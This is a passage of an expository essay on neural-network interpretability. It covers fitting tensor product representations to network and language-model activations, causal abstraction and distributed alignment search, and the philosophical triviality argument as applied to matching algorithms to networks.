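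Left-to-right positions are a valid way to write down a list, yet they failed to fit the vectors, which shows that the formula does not fit just any vectors. Using more roles, which adds adjustable numbers, does not guarantee a better fit, since 729 neighbour roles did worse than 21 bidirectional ones.

A good fit still doesn't identify the network's code exactly, because a richer scheme can fit a poorer code. Suppose a network recorded only left-to-right positions. The bidirectional scheme would fit it perfectly by giving the same vector to every role with the same number of letters before it. So the bidirectional scheme's success shows that it captures everything the decoder needs, but the network's vectors may record less. To find out, someone would have to simplify the fitted formula until removing anything more made it fail. McCoy and colleagues did not try this, because they wanted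 to know whether the vectors have this kind of structure at all. For the same reason, they accept that the formula covers a whole family of related codes and that fitting it doesn't show which one the network uses.

They also do not claim that the encoder ever computes a tensor product. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes the structure of a finished feather and leaves others to explain how it grew. By the mechanists' standard, their account is a partial explanation, because it describes the vector that the encoder passes to the other half of the network but not how the encoder produces it. An extracted state machine that matches only the network's outputs does not describe that vector at all.

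### More architectures and more tasks

Reversing lists with one kind of network could be a special case, so the researchers added two more tasks, copying a list and interleaving it from both ends (QMZVR becomes QRMVZ), and three more architectures. The first was a plain layered network. The second was a transformer, whose decoder has access to a separate vector for every letter. Each of those vectors may only need to hold one letter, so the third was a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder receives a single vector that must hold the whole list.

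The bidirectional scheme fitted all twelve combinations of architecture and task. Its accuracy, averaged over ten networks for each combination, was 0.973 for the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists and above 0.99 for the other eleven. Left-to-right roles generally fitted better than right-to-left roles for copying and worse for reversing, and neither fitted most of the interleaving networks well. How a network encodes a list therefore seems to depend on what the task requires.

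A further experiment supports this. The researchers trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The bag-of-words scheme, which had failed everywhere else, fitted reasonably well. But the best scheme reached only 0.871 for the standard transformer and 0.935 for the recurrent network. Either these networks have a less regular code, or they have a regular one that none of the tested schemes captures.

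The accuracies count correct outputs, so the formula can leave out part of a vector without lowering them. Zhang and McCoy measured both the accuracy and the formula's fit to the activations in recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-item sequences. The decoders were right 99.97% of the time with the formula's vectors, although the formula accounted for only about 94% of the variation in the activations. The remaining 6% evidently makes little difference to the output, so an explanation of the network's answers can leave it out, but a complete description of the vector would have to include it.

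### Language models

A large language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each of its many layers produces one vector per token, and no encoder compresses the sentence into a single vector. McCoy and colleagues first examined the vector at the full stop, the first point where the model has processed the complete sentence. They used seven open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8b from Meta, Gemma-3-27b from Google and GPT-OSS-20b from OpenAI, and three kinds of text: lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, and sentences with more varied grammar.

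To see what was in these vectors, they trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector alone. It reconstructed all of the simple sentences, usually more than 85% of the lists, and usually more than half of the complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure. They then gave it vectors from the fitted formula instead. With subject, verb and object as the roles, it still reconstructed all of the simple sentences. With bidirectional roles, it did about as well on the lists as with the real vectors, and better on the complex sentences.

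For the complex sentences, the researchers also tried grammatical roles, which give each word its place in a linguist's tree diagram. These fitted clearly worse than counting words from both ends. They suspected that this was because the small transformer had learned to output words in order, so they trained new ones to output the tree, but counting still fitted better. At the full stop, these models therefore seem to store a sentence more like a numbered list than a tree.

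Zhang and McCoy report a lower figure for such vectors. In three language models, a formula with subject, verb and object roles accounted for somewhat over 60% of the variation in the vectors at the full stop, though they used a very narrow set of sentences. The formula accounted for over 90% in models built to turn a sentence into a single vector. Zhang and McCoy suggest the language models' figure was lower because training never specifically required these models to sum up the sentence at the full stop.

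These experiments show that someone can read the structure out of the vectors. They do not show that the language models use it, because the reading was done by a new network. McCoy and colleagues therefore turned to GPT-OSS-20b and had it do six tasks:

- working out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program
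- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a past-tense sentence to the present tense
- turning a statement into a yes-or-no question

They replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the input with vectors from the formula, at every layer and for every token that varied between problems. Then they let GPT-OSS produce its answer as usual. The work took a little over 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

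In the best scheme, each token's vector holds that token and all the earlier ones. In *The spy helped the poet*, for example, the vector at *helped* would hold *The*, *spy* and *helped*, each in a role that combines its own place in the sentence with the place of *helped*. GPT-OSS did almost as well with this scheme as with its own vectors, with the largest gap, 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse.

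The roles came from the researchers' knowledge of the tasks. In arithmetic, a role records whether a number is negative and which operations have come before it. In the programs, a role might be "second element of the list *y*, which is the first list to be defined". DISCOVER can measure how well proposed roles fit, but in this form it cannot generate them. Soulos and others showed in 2020 that a version of it can learn the roles too. In five of the six tasks, the best-fitting scheme also had more roles than the best-fitting general-purpose one, for example 3,771 against 1,329 for the programs. On the logic problems it had fewer, 1,772 against 1,956.

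### Editing a vector by adding and subtracting

If a vector is a sum of symbols in positions, we should be able to change one symbol and leave the rest alone, as with CA and BA. The researchers took a network's own vector for QMZ, subtracted the formula's vector for Z in third position, and added the formula's vector for U in that position. If the network works as described, it should now behave as if the list had been QMU. This edit changes every number in the vector by a precise amount and doesn't require finding one unit that stands for the third letter.

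On the list networks, these edits worked nearly every time. On GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on a hundred examples each, and the edits worked 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits changed a symbol. For example, GPT-OSS answers −14 when given −2 + 3 × −4, and it should answer −34 after an edit that turns the 3 into an 8. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits changed a symbol's position. One moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, so that *The economists stopped the polite tourists* became a sentence about polite economists. This worked 98% of the time in the present-tense task. Moving a prepositional phrase, which requires many changes at once, worked 89% of the time. McCoy and colleagues take the failures as one sign that the network is only approximately symbolic, as limitivism holds.

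Because each vector in GPT-OSS also holds information about earlier words, changing *spy* to *astronaut* meant editing the vectors of *spy* and of every later word. When the researchers edited only the word's own vectors, changing a symbol still worked almost as well, but changing a position worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors and spreads information about its position across the vectors of later words.

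The edits might still have moved words to another place in the line without regard for grammar. To see the difference, compare two sentences in which *popular* moves from fifth to eighth place. In *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian*, it moves from the phrase describing the dancer to the object, the librarian. In *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian*, it moves from the object to the phrase describing the object. If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, the edit made for one sentence should work equally well on the other. In the present-tense task, the right edit worked every time on such sentences, and the swapped edit, made for the other sentence, never did. With relative clauses (*the miner who the careful professor stops*), the result was less clear, and swapped edits worked up to 61% of the time. So the edits act on grammatical position, but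 word order also seems to matter for some sentences.

Zhang and McCoy compared the formula's edits with activation patching, a standard technique that copies activations from one run of a network into another. They gave language models a sentence such as *the linguist will see the student*, followed by its passive version with the last word missing. To find where a model stores *linguist*, a researcher would normally run it a second time with *actor* and copy activations across, one layer and token at a time. Zhang and McCoy instead used the formula to compute the difference between the two runs. Across all layers and tokens, the effects of the formula's edits on the answers correlated at 0.9998 or higher with those of real patching in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20b. The formula therefore captured the part of the difference that affects the models' answers.

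The edits provide causal evidence for the description that a close fit alone would not. They are also relevant to a philosophical debate from the 1990s about whether a constituent that exists only as one term in a sum can cause anything.

### Combinations that the formula has never met

The formula can fit closely even if the network's code has no separate symbols and positions. If the symbol and position vectors have enough dimensions, *W* can assign an arbitrary vector to every combination, as a lookup table would. The vectors for *cats* as subject and *cats* as object could then have nothing in common.

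McCoy and colleagues tested DISCOVER on two encoders whose codes they knew. One was a true tensor product representation, and the other had a random vector for each combination of letter and position. DISCOVER fitted both well on combinations that had appeared in the fitting. When they withheld some combinations, for example by leaving out every list with C in third place, the formula still worked on those combinations for the first encoder but failed completely for the second.

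They then applied the same test to the trained networks, against a demanding baseline. For example, the list AMCDQW might have three letters in places where they never appeared during fitting: A in first, C in third and D in fourth. A formula without a systematic code could at best place M, Q and W correctly and distribute the other three letters at random. Only one of the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible arrangements is right, so it would succeed one time in six. In general, the baseline for *n* new combinations of letter and place is 1/*n*!, or about 4% for four.

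Eleven of the twelve kinds of list network did much better than this when there were several new combinations. The exception was the standard transformer that interleaved lists. The full-stop vectors also did much better in all seven language models, except in some of their first layers. In GPT-OSS, five of the six tasks passed and arithmetic failed. So for arithmetic, the close fit and the successful edits don't show whether GPT-OSS stores "3 as the second number" as a 3 in a position or as a unit of its own.

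To pass, the fits to language models needed an added penalty on long symbol and position vectors, which makes a lookup table harder to build. In preliminary runs on three of the models, the formula got between 86% and 90% of the examples with five new combinations right with the penalty, and none without it. In arithmetic, the penalty raised accuracy on two new combinations from 8% to 43%, still below the baseline of 50%. Without the penalty, the fitting procedure may produce a lookup table even when the network has a systematic code, but the penalty cannot create a regularity that the network lacks.

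The networks had been trained on these combinations, even though the formula had not been fitted to them. Networks often handle new combinations badly. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences where *hedgehog* appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for the combinations in its training data. They compare this to a table of word vectors in which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* comes out close to *queen*. If the training text had never contained *queen*, training would not have put its vector in the right place. A formula that fits a network's vectors perfectly may therefore still mispredict what the network does with a word in an unfamiliar position.

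### Squares and colours on a game board

A separate group, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), tested the same idea on OthelloGPT in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Viégas, Wattenberg and others had trained this small transformer for a 2022 paper to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Its training data didn't describe the board, but earlier work had found that one can read the position of the pieces from its activations. This required 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares, representing whether the square is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece.

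Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and these three states, which they call colours, as fillers. They trained a probe, a small decoder that reads information out of a network's activations, with one vector per square and one per colour. It identified the state of a square 99% of the time. When each square's vector had 64 numbers, this was unremarkable because the probe could simply relabel the 192 directions. But it still reached 99% with 52 numbers per square, which is too few for relabelling and requires little more than half as many adjustable numbers as the separate directions. A general-purpose compression of those directions to the same size reached only 85%. When the researchers swapped one colour for another on a chosen square, after trying a range of strengths for each edit, the predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules of Othello require.

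But a probe of the same design also reached 99% on made-up vectors in which every combination of square and colour had a random code, so high accuracy was no evidence that OthelloGPT represents squares and colours separately. Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does. They looked instead at the probe's learned square vectors. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of the squares whose vectors were closest were neighbours on the board, far more than for the random codes. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, against 24% for the random codes. Some of the board layout in these vectors comes from the probe and from the way pieces tend to be arranged in real games, and the rest has to come from OthelloGPT.

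## Testing a symbolic description by intervention

McCoy and colleagues edited vectors in GPT-OSS and checked whether its answers changed as expected from the symbolic description. Causal abstraction is a general test of this kind. It requires corresponding interventions on the network and the symbolic description to have corresponding effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mathematics, and Geiger, Harding and Icard use it to define what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm.

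### Two circuits with the same answers

If each of the four items in the equality task is either 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible inputs. The familiar circuit works out P and Q (whether each pair matches) and compares them. Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a second circuit, which works out P but never uses it. Another part of this circuit computes the answer from all four items in a single step.

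Both circuits give the correct output for all sixteen inputs, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs. Reading their internal values doesn't help either, because each circuit has a part that always equals P. We have to change that part. Given 0, 0, 1, 1, both circuits output "yes". If we set that part to "different" in each circuit and leave everything else alone, the first circuit's output switches to "no", but the second's is still "yes".

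This bears on "represent", one of Craver's filler terms. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that part of a system represents a property in a task only if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can be wrong about the property. In the second circuit, the part that equals P carries the information, but the circuit doesn't use it. In the first, the circuit treats two identical items as different when the intervention makes P wrong, which shows both that the circuit uses P and how an error in P affects its answer.

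### The condition

There are two ways to find out what state the symbolic description should be in after an intervention. One is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into symbols. The other is to translate the intervention into symbols first and then run the symbolic description. If the description is right, both routes end in the same state:

*τ*(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, *ω*(*i*))

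- *L* is the low-level system, here the network, and *H* is the high-level one, here the symbolic description.
- *i* is an intervention on the network, such as setting two hidden units to chosen values.
- Run(*L*, *i*) is the complete list of values that the network's units take on while the intervention is in force.
- *τ* (tau) translates such a list into values for the symbolic variables.
- *ω* (omega) translates the intervention on the network into an intervention on the symbolic description, such as setting P to "different".

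The equation must hold for every intervention that *ω* can translate. The two translations must also reach every state and every intervention of the symbolic description, so that the description has no variables or values without a counterpart in the network. The translations don't have to cover every state of the network. If we intervene only by choosing inputs and compare only the final answers, the condition requires only that the description and the network give the same outputs.

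### A network worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network of thirteen units that meets this condition for the first circuit. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes differences:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

The second hidden layer compares the two pairs and also passes their differences on:

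*k*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), *k*₂ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂), *k*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂), *k*₄ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄)

The output is

*y* = ReLU(*k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄).

In the translation into symbols, an output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The pair *h*₁, *h*₂ means "same" if the two values are equal and "different" otherwise, and likewise for *h*₃, *h*₄.

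We run the network on 0, 0, 1, 0, whose first pair matches and whose second pair differs. We then run it on 1, 0, 0, 0, whose first pair differs, and copy *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second run into the first.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Input 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
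| First input, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

Both inputs get the answer "no", but the swap gives "yes", as the circuit predicts. If we feed the circuit 0, 0, 1, 0 and set P to "different", both pairs count as different, and the answer is "yes".

(The paper prints the last two weights as 0.99 without the minus signs, which must be a misprint. With plus signs the output would be 1.99 before the swap and 1.98 after it, so the answer would be "no" both times. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a larger version of the network, and their formula subtracts both terms.)

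This network is small enough that we can check every swap instead of relying on one success. Let *p* be the difference between the first two items, ignoring its sign, and *q* the difference between the last two. The output is then ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)). With items of 0 or 1, both differences are 0 or 1, so every swap leads to one of four cases. If both are 0, the output is 0. If only one is 1, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both are 1, the value inside the ReLU is −1.98, so the output is 0. The circuit gives the same four answers. The weight of 0.99 has to be smaller than 1, because otherwise the output would be 0 in all four cases.

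If the items could be any numbers, the network would make mistakes and no longer always match the circuit. For example, with one pair 0.001 apart and the other 1 apart, the output is about 0.008, or "no", although both pairs differ and the correct answer is "yes". The match also fails for some hidden values that no input produces. If we set *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 1 while the second pair matches, the two values are equal, so they translate to "same" and the circuit predicts "yes". But the network adds them to get a difference of 2, and its output is 0.02, or "no".

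Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore translate hidden values only if some input produces them. Activation patching, here called an interchange intervention, is the natural experiment under this restriction. Like the swap above, it takes activations from a run on one input, the source, and puts them into a run on another, the base. Their larger network has three possible items and so 3⁴ = 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources, one for each pair. The researchers checked by computer that the network and the circuit agree.

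### Grouping units into variables

A constructive abstraction gives each symbolic variable its own group of units, as in the worked network. To build one, we divide the units into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable, and may leave some units out. We then specify which combinations of activations in each group stand for which value of its variable. These choices determine both *τ* and *ω*, and the description is a constructive abstraction if the condition then holds.

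Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such grouping consists of three steps. The first leaves out variables, the second merges several variables into one, and the third merges several values into one. In the worked network, leaving out the second hidden layer reduces thirteen variables to nine, and the output then depends directly on the first hidden layer. Merging *h*₁ with *h*₂ and *h*₃ with *h*₄ reduces the nine to seven, the number in the circuit. Merging values then turns each pair of numbers into "same" or "different".

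Merging values loses information, but it can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, the example network outputs "no" for 0, 0, 1, 0 because the second pair differs, and would do so whichever of the two items was larger.

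### Changing coordinates first

Training rarely assigns each variable its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network that has two hidden units and answers "true" if both of its inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂, *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

It outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the input 1, 1, where the sum is about 1.88.

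Suppose someone proposes that *h*₁ stands for the first input and *h*₂ for the second. To test this, they take 0, 1 as the base and copy in *h*₁ from a run on 1, 1. If the proposal were right, both inputs would now count as 1 and the network would answer "true". But *h*₁ is 0.60 and *h*₂ is 0.94, so their sum is only 1.54 and the network answers "false". The copied value is too low because it also depends on the second input.

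If they first rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates equal the two inputs. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1), and the swap changes it to (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives *h*₁ = 0.60 and *h*₂ = 1.28, and the network now outputs "true", as predicted. The network is the same in both experiments, so the first failure came from the choice of coordinates.

A swap in rotated coordinates usually changes both hidden units, by amounts that depend on their previous values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the digits of a number to explain why this still counts as setting a variable to a value. Changing the tens digit of 347 to 0 gives 307, and doing the same to 582 gives 502, so the operation doesn't set the whole number to a fixed value. It still counts because we can change the tens digit and the units digit in either order with the same result, and if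 we change the tens digit twice, only the last change affects the result.

A translation here is a one-to-one change of variables. A symbolic description is an abstraction under translation if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use this idea to define implementation. By their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some translation from an agreed class, such as rotations.

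The class makes a large difference. Take the circuit that computes P and ignores it. We can describe its states in terms of P and Q, since Q is "same" exactly when P and the answer agree (counting "same" and "yes" as 1, and "different" and "no" as 0). Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares P with Q. But to set P to "different" without changing Q, we must both fix the part that equals P and rewire the part that computes the answer so that it outputs "yes" exactly when the last two items differ. Many people would say that a circuit that needs such rewiring doesn't really use the algorithm. If any translation is allowed, the definition becomes far too broad. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under mild assumptions, a network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for it.

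Changing coordinates can also destroy a good match. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) give an example with two variables that are each 0 or 1. The new first coordinate records whether the two variables differ, and the second is unchanged. Setting the first variable to 0 is a simple intervention in the old coordinates. In the new ones, it means copying the second coordinate into the first, which no longer sets anything to a fixed value. They prove that a change of coordinates is safe for every constructive abstraction built on given groups only if it mixes coordinates solely within groups, apart from moving coordinates to new places. A group of coordinates can therefore stand for P even if no single coordinate in it has its own meaning, so researchers should swap the whole group.

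### Learning the rotation

With two hidden units, one can find the right rotation by trying a few angles. With hundreds, this is hopeless. Even without rotations, there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore let a learning procedure find the rotation. Their method, distributed alignment search, takes a trained network and a symbolic description, keeps both fixed, and adjusts only the matrix *R* that rotates the hidden vector. The researchers choose a layer and assign a number of rotated coordinates to each symbolic variable. The procedure then repeats these steps:

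1. Draw a base input and a source input at random, and pick a variable to swap, such as P.
2. Run the symbolic description on the base with P set to the value it has for the source. Its answer is the target.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both hidden vectors.
4. Replace the coordinates assigned to P in the base's vector with those from the source's, rotate the result back, and let the network finish.
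5. Adjust *R* slightly so that the network gives the target answer a higher probability.

If *h* is the base's hidden vector and *s* the source's, the vector after the swap is

*R*⁻¹(keep(*Rh*) + take(*Rs*)),

where "take" sets every coordinate to zero except those assigned to P, and "keep" does the opposite. Some examples swap P and Q together, each from its own source. For the equality task, the researchers used 640,000 examples, and the search took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

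The procedure searches for coordinates that have the right effect on the final answer when swapped, without any information about which vectors mean "same". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it as a "what-then-where" method, because researchers must first decide what algorithm to look for and then search for where the network might carry it out.

In the original method, researchers guess how many coordinates to assign to each variable, and may have to try several numbers. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number along with the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining coordinates, which belong to no variable, as holding activity that has no effect on the behaviour in question.

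### Scoring the match

A trained network rarely passes every test, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the symbolic description predicts. If the base and source in each pair were the same input, no swap would change anything, and the score would only measure how often the network's output matches the description's.

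The two-unit network has four inputs, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of base and source. If we wrongly take *h*₁ to stand for the first input and swap it in all sixteen, the network still gives the predicted answer fifteen times, a score of 94%. The only failure is the swap worked through above. The predicted answer is "false" in twelve of the sixteen cases, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. After the rotation, the score is 100%.

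A score therefore has to be compared with a baseline. Geiger, Wu and colleagues balanced the two answers in the equality task, so guessing would score about 50%. Even a perfect score on a sample of interventions doesn't show that the formal condition holds, because that condition covers every intervention that *ω* can translate. The items in the task are vectors of arbitrary numbers, so nobody could try all the swaps.

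### What the search found on the equality task

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers until they made no errors, even on new items. They then tested three symbolic descriptions, all of which give the right answer to every input. The first works out P and Q and compares them. The second works out only P and does the rest in one step. The third merely copies the first item and leaves all the work to the last step. These are the best scores from three searches, measured on the examples used in the search, for layers of 16 units with 8 coordinates per variable:

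| Variables in the description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| P only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First item | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In the first layer, the description with P and Q matched perfectly, and the one that copies the first item did hardly better than guessing. Without a rotation, the best score for P and Q with groups of individual units was 0.60, but the researchers tried only groups of neighbouring units. The unrotated axes closest to the learned ones scored 0.73.

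The description with P alone scored 0.90, but it should score about as well as the first, because a rotation that lets someone swap P and Q separately should also let them swap P and leave Q alone. The search probably missed the best rotation. Both descriptions scored 0.99 with 32 units and 16 coordinates per variable. A low score may therefore reflect a poor search or a poor description.

A high score can mislead too, as the researchers found with BERT, an early language model from Google. They had further trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, *A man is talking to someone in a taxi* entails *A man is talking to someone in a car*. Their symbolic description has one variable for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer.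 This description scored 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers.

They then searched for a second rotation within the coordinates that stood for entailment, to see whether half of them held the identity of one of the two words. This scored up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored both words but not yet computed the relation between them. The first test could not detect this, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. On the equality task, the same search within the coordinates for P scored 0.51, no better than guessing, so these networks do seem to store whether the first pair matches and not just the items themselves.

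The scores may fall in the deeper layers because the network has already combined P and Q into an answer, leaving no separate P to swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, and its results make this explanation less certain. With rotations, the scores again dropped sharply by the third layer, but with a more flexible, non-linear alignment map, they were nearly perfect in every layer. Either the deeper layers still hold P and Q in a form that no rotation can separate, or the map was flexible enough to produce the match by itself.

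## Ruling out a match that any network would pass

With a flexible alignment map, the networks trained on the equality task scored almost perfectly in every layer. That score means little if the same kind of map would score well on any network. In the triviality argument, philosophers claimed decades ago that if we may pair physical states with computational states however we like, we can describe any system as carrying out any computation. In 2025 researchers proved a similar result for neural networks. They also trained maps that matched an algorithm to networks that had learned nothing.

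### The stone and the wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version in 1988, in his book *Representation and Reality*. He considered finite-state machines that have no inputs and simply run through a series of states. The four-state machine that tracks whether a string has an even number of 0s and of 1s becomes such a machine if we fix its input as 0000. It then alternates between "both counts even" and "only the 0s odd", and its run has five stages. With Putnam's method, we can show that a stone does the same:

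1. Pick a period of five minutes and give each stage of the run one minute.
2. Note the stone's complete physical state in each minute, and call these states *s*₁ to *s*₅. They all differ, because light, heat and gravity from outside keep changing the stone slightly.
3. Define "both counts even" for the stone as being in *s*₁, *s*₃ or *s*₅, and "only the 0s odd" as being in *s*₂ or *s*₄.
4. Follow the stone through the five minutes. The laws of physics take it from *s*₁ to *s*₂, then to *s*₃ and so on. By our definition, they take it from "both counts even" to "only the 0s odd" and back, as the machine's rules require.

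A different definition in step 3 would match the stone to any other run of five stages. Putnam used this result against functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. If a stone carries out every computation, carrying out the right one can't be what gives something a mind.

John Searle made a similar point in 1992. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle concluded that computation is something an observer assigns to a system, not a physical property of it.

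### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers answered Putnam in his 1996 paper *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He first objected that the stone matches only what the machine did, while the machine's rules also cover what it would have done given other input. If the second symbol had been a 1, the machine would have moved to "both counts odd". No state of the stone stands for "both counts odd", so the match doesn't cover this case. Chalmers required a match to hold for counterfactual cases too, those that could have come up but didn't.

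He then found that this requirement is too weak by itself, because a device that only records the symbols it receives can meet it. Every possible record determines a state of the counting machine, so we can pair the record 01 with "both counts odd", the record 00 with "both counts even", and so on. This pairing holds for all strings, including those that never came up. But the device doesn't count anything, and whoever writes down the pairing has to do the counting.

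Chalmers therefore also required the system to have separate parts. He described machines whose state is a list of values, with a rule for how each value depends on the others. A physical system implements such a machine only if each value has its own part of the system and the parts affect one another as the rules require. For the equality task, one part would have to stand for P (whether the first pair matches) and another for Q (whether the second pair does), and changing the first would have to produce the right effect whatever the state of the second. A simple record of the inputs has no such parts.

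Causal abstraction seems to meet both of Chalmers's requirements, because interventions test counterfactual cases and each variable has its own group of units. But when researchers change coordinates first, a "part" is whatever the new coordinates pick out. If we allow every change of coordinates, requiring separate parts no longer rules out much.

### A theorem about neural networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, proves this for interchange interventions, which swap in only values that some input produces. If five assumptions hold, then for any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is a one-to-one change of coordinates in each layer under which the network passes every such test of the algorithm.

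1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different vectors in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. The researchers proved that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through small equality networks and found no two with the same hidden vector.
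3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one vector that makes the network give it, with no tie for first place. Some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice.
4. The network is large enough. The algorithm's variables must fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

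The equality task with items of 0 or 1 illustrates the idea of the proof. We can number the sixteen inputs by reading each as a binary number, so that 0, 0, 1, 1 is number 3 and 0, 1, 0, 0 is number 4. Suppose a hidden layer has three units. Since different inputs produce different vectors, the map can replace each vector with the number of its input, written three times. Input 3 becomes (3, 3, 3) and input 4 becomes (4, 4, 4). Let the first coordinate stand for P and the second for Q, with the third as the spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so the first determines P and the second determines Q.

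If we swap the first coordinate of input 4 into a run on input 3, we get (4, 3, 3), which no input produces. The map has to turn this back into a vector of activations, and so far nothing determines which one. The first pair of input 4 differs and the second pair of input 3 matches, so the algorithm answers "no". We therefore choose any unused vector for which the network answers "no", and let the map send (4, 3, 3) there. We do the same for every other combination. We never run out of unused vectors, because a tiny change to a vector doesn't change the network's answer. Each answer therefore has uncountably many vectors, while the swaps produce only countably many combinations.

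The network contributes very little to this match, because the person building the map looks up the algorithm's answer and picks a vector that produces it. If the first coordinate stood for the first item instead of P, the same numbers would still work, and only some of the looked-up answers would change. The numbers work like the record of inputs in Chalmers's example. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because it also covers accounts of implementation that require the right causal structure.

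### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so the researchers tried to learn such maps from examples. They used a reversible neural network as their flexible map. This network can turn activations into new coordinates and back without loss, and the researchers could make it more or less complex by changing its size.

They began with the equality task. In untrained networks with random weights, their most complex map reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy for the algorithm that compares P with Q, where guessing would score about 50%. As the networks learned the task, simpler maps became about as accurate as the most complex one.

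For a related task, they could compare the maps with a known answer. This task has six items in three pairs, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm first checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match. Another checks the middle pair separately from the other two. The researchers trained some networks to use the first algorithm, with each variable in its own units, and others to use the second. Linear maps, here rotations and reflections, gave the right algorithm a perfect score in the layer concerned and the wrong one about 75% or 65%. With the flexible map, the difference almost disappeared. (The comparison favours simple maps, since the training put the variables into separate units.)

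The experiments on language models used a name-completion task. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and the algorithm chooses the other name. The researchers applied it to four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Pythia is a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The researchers trained each map on about a million swaps.

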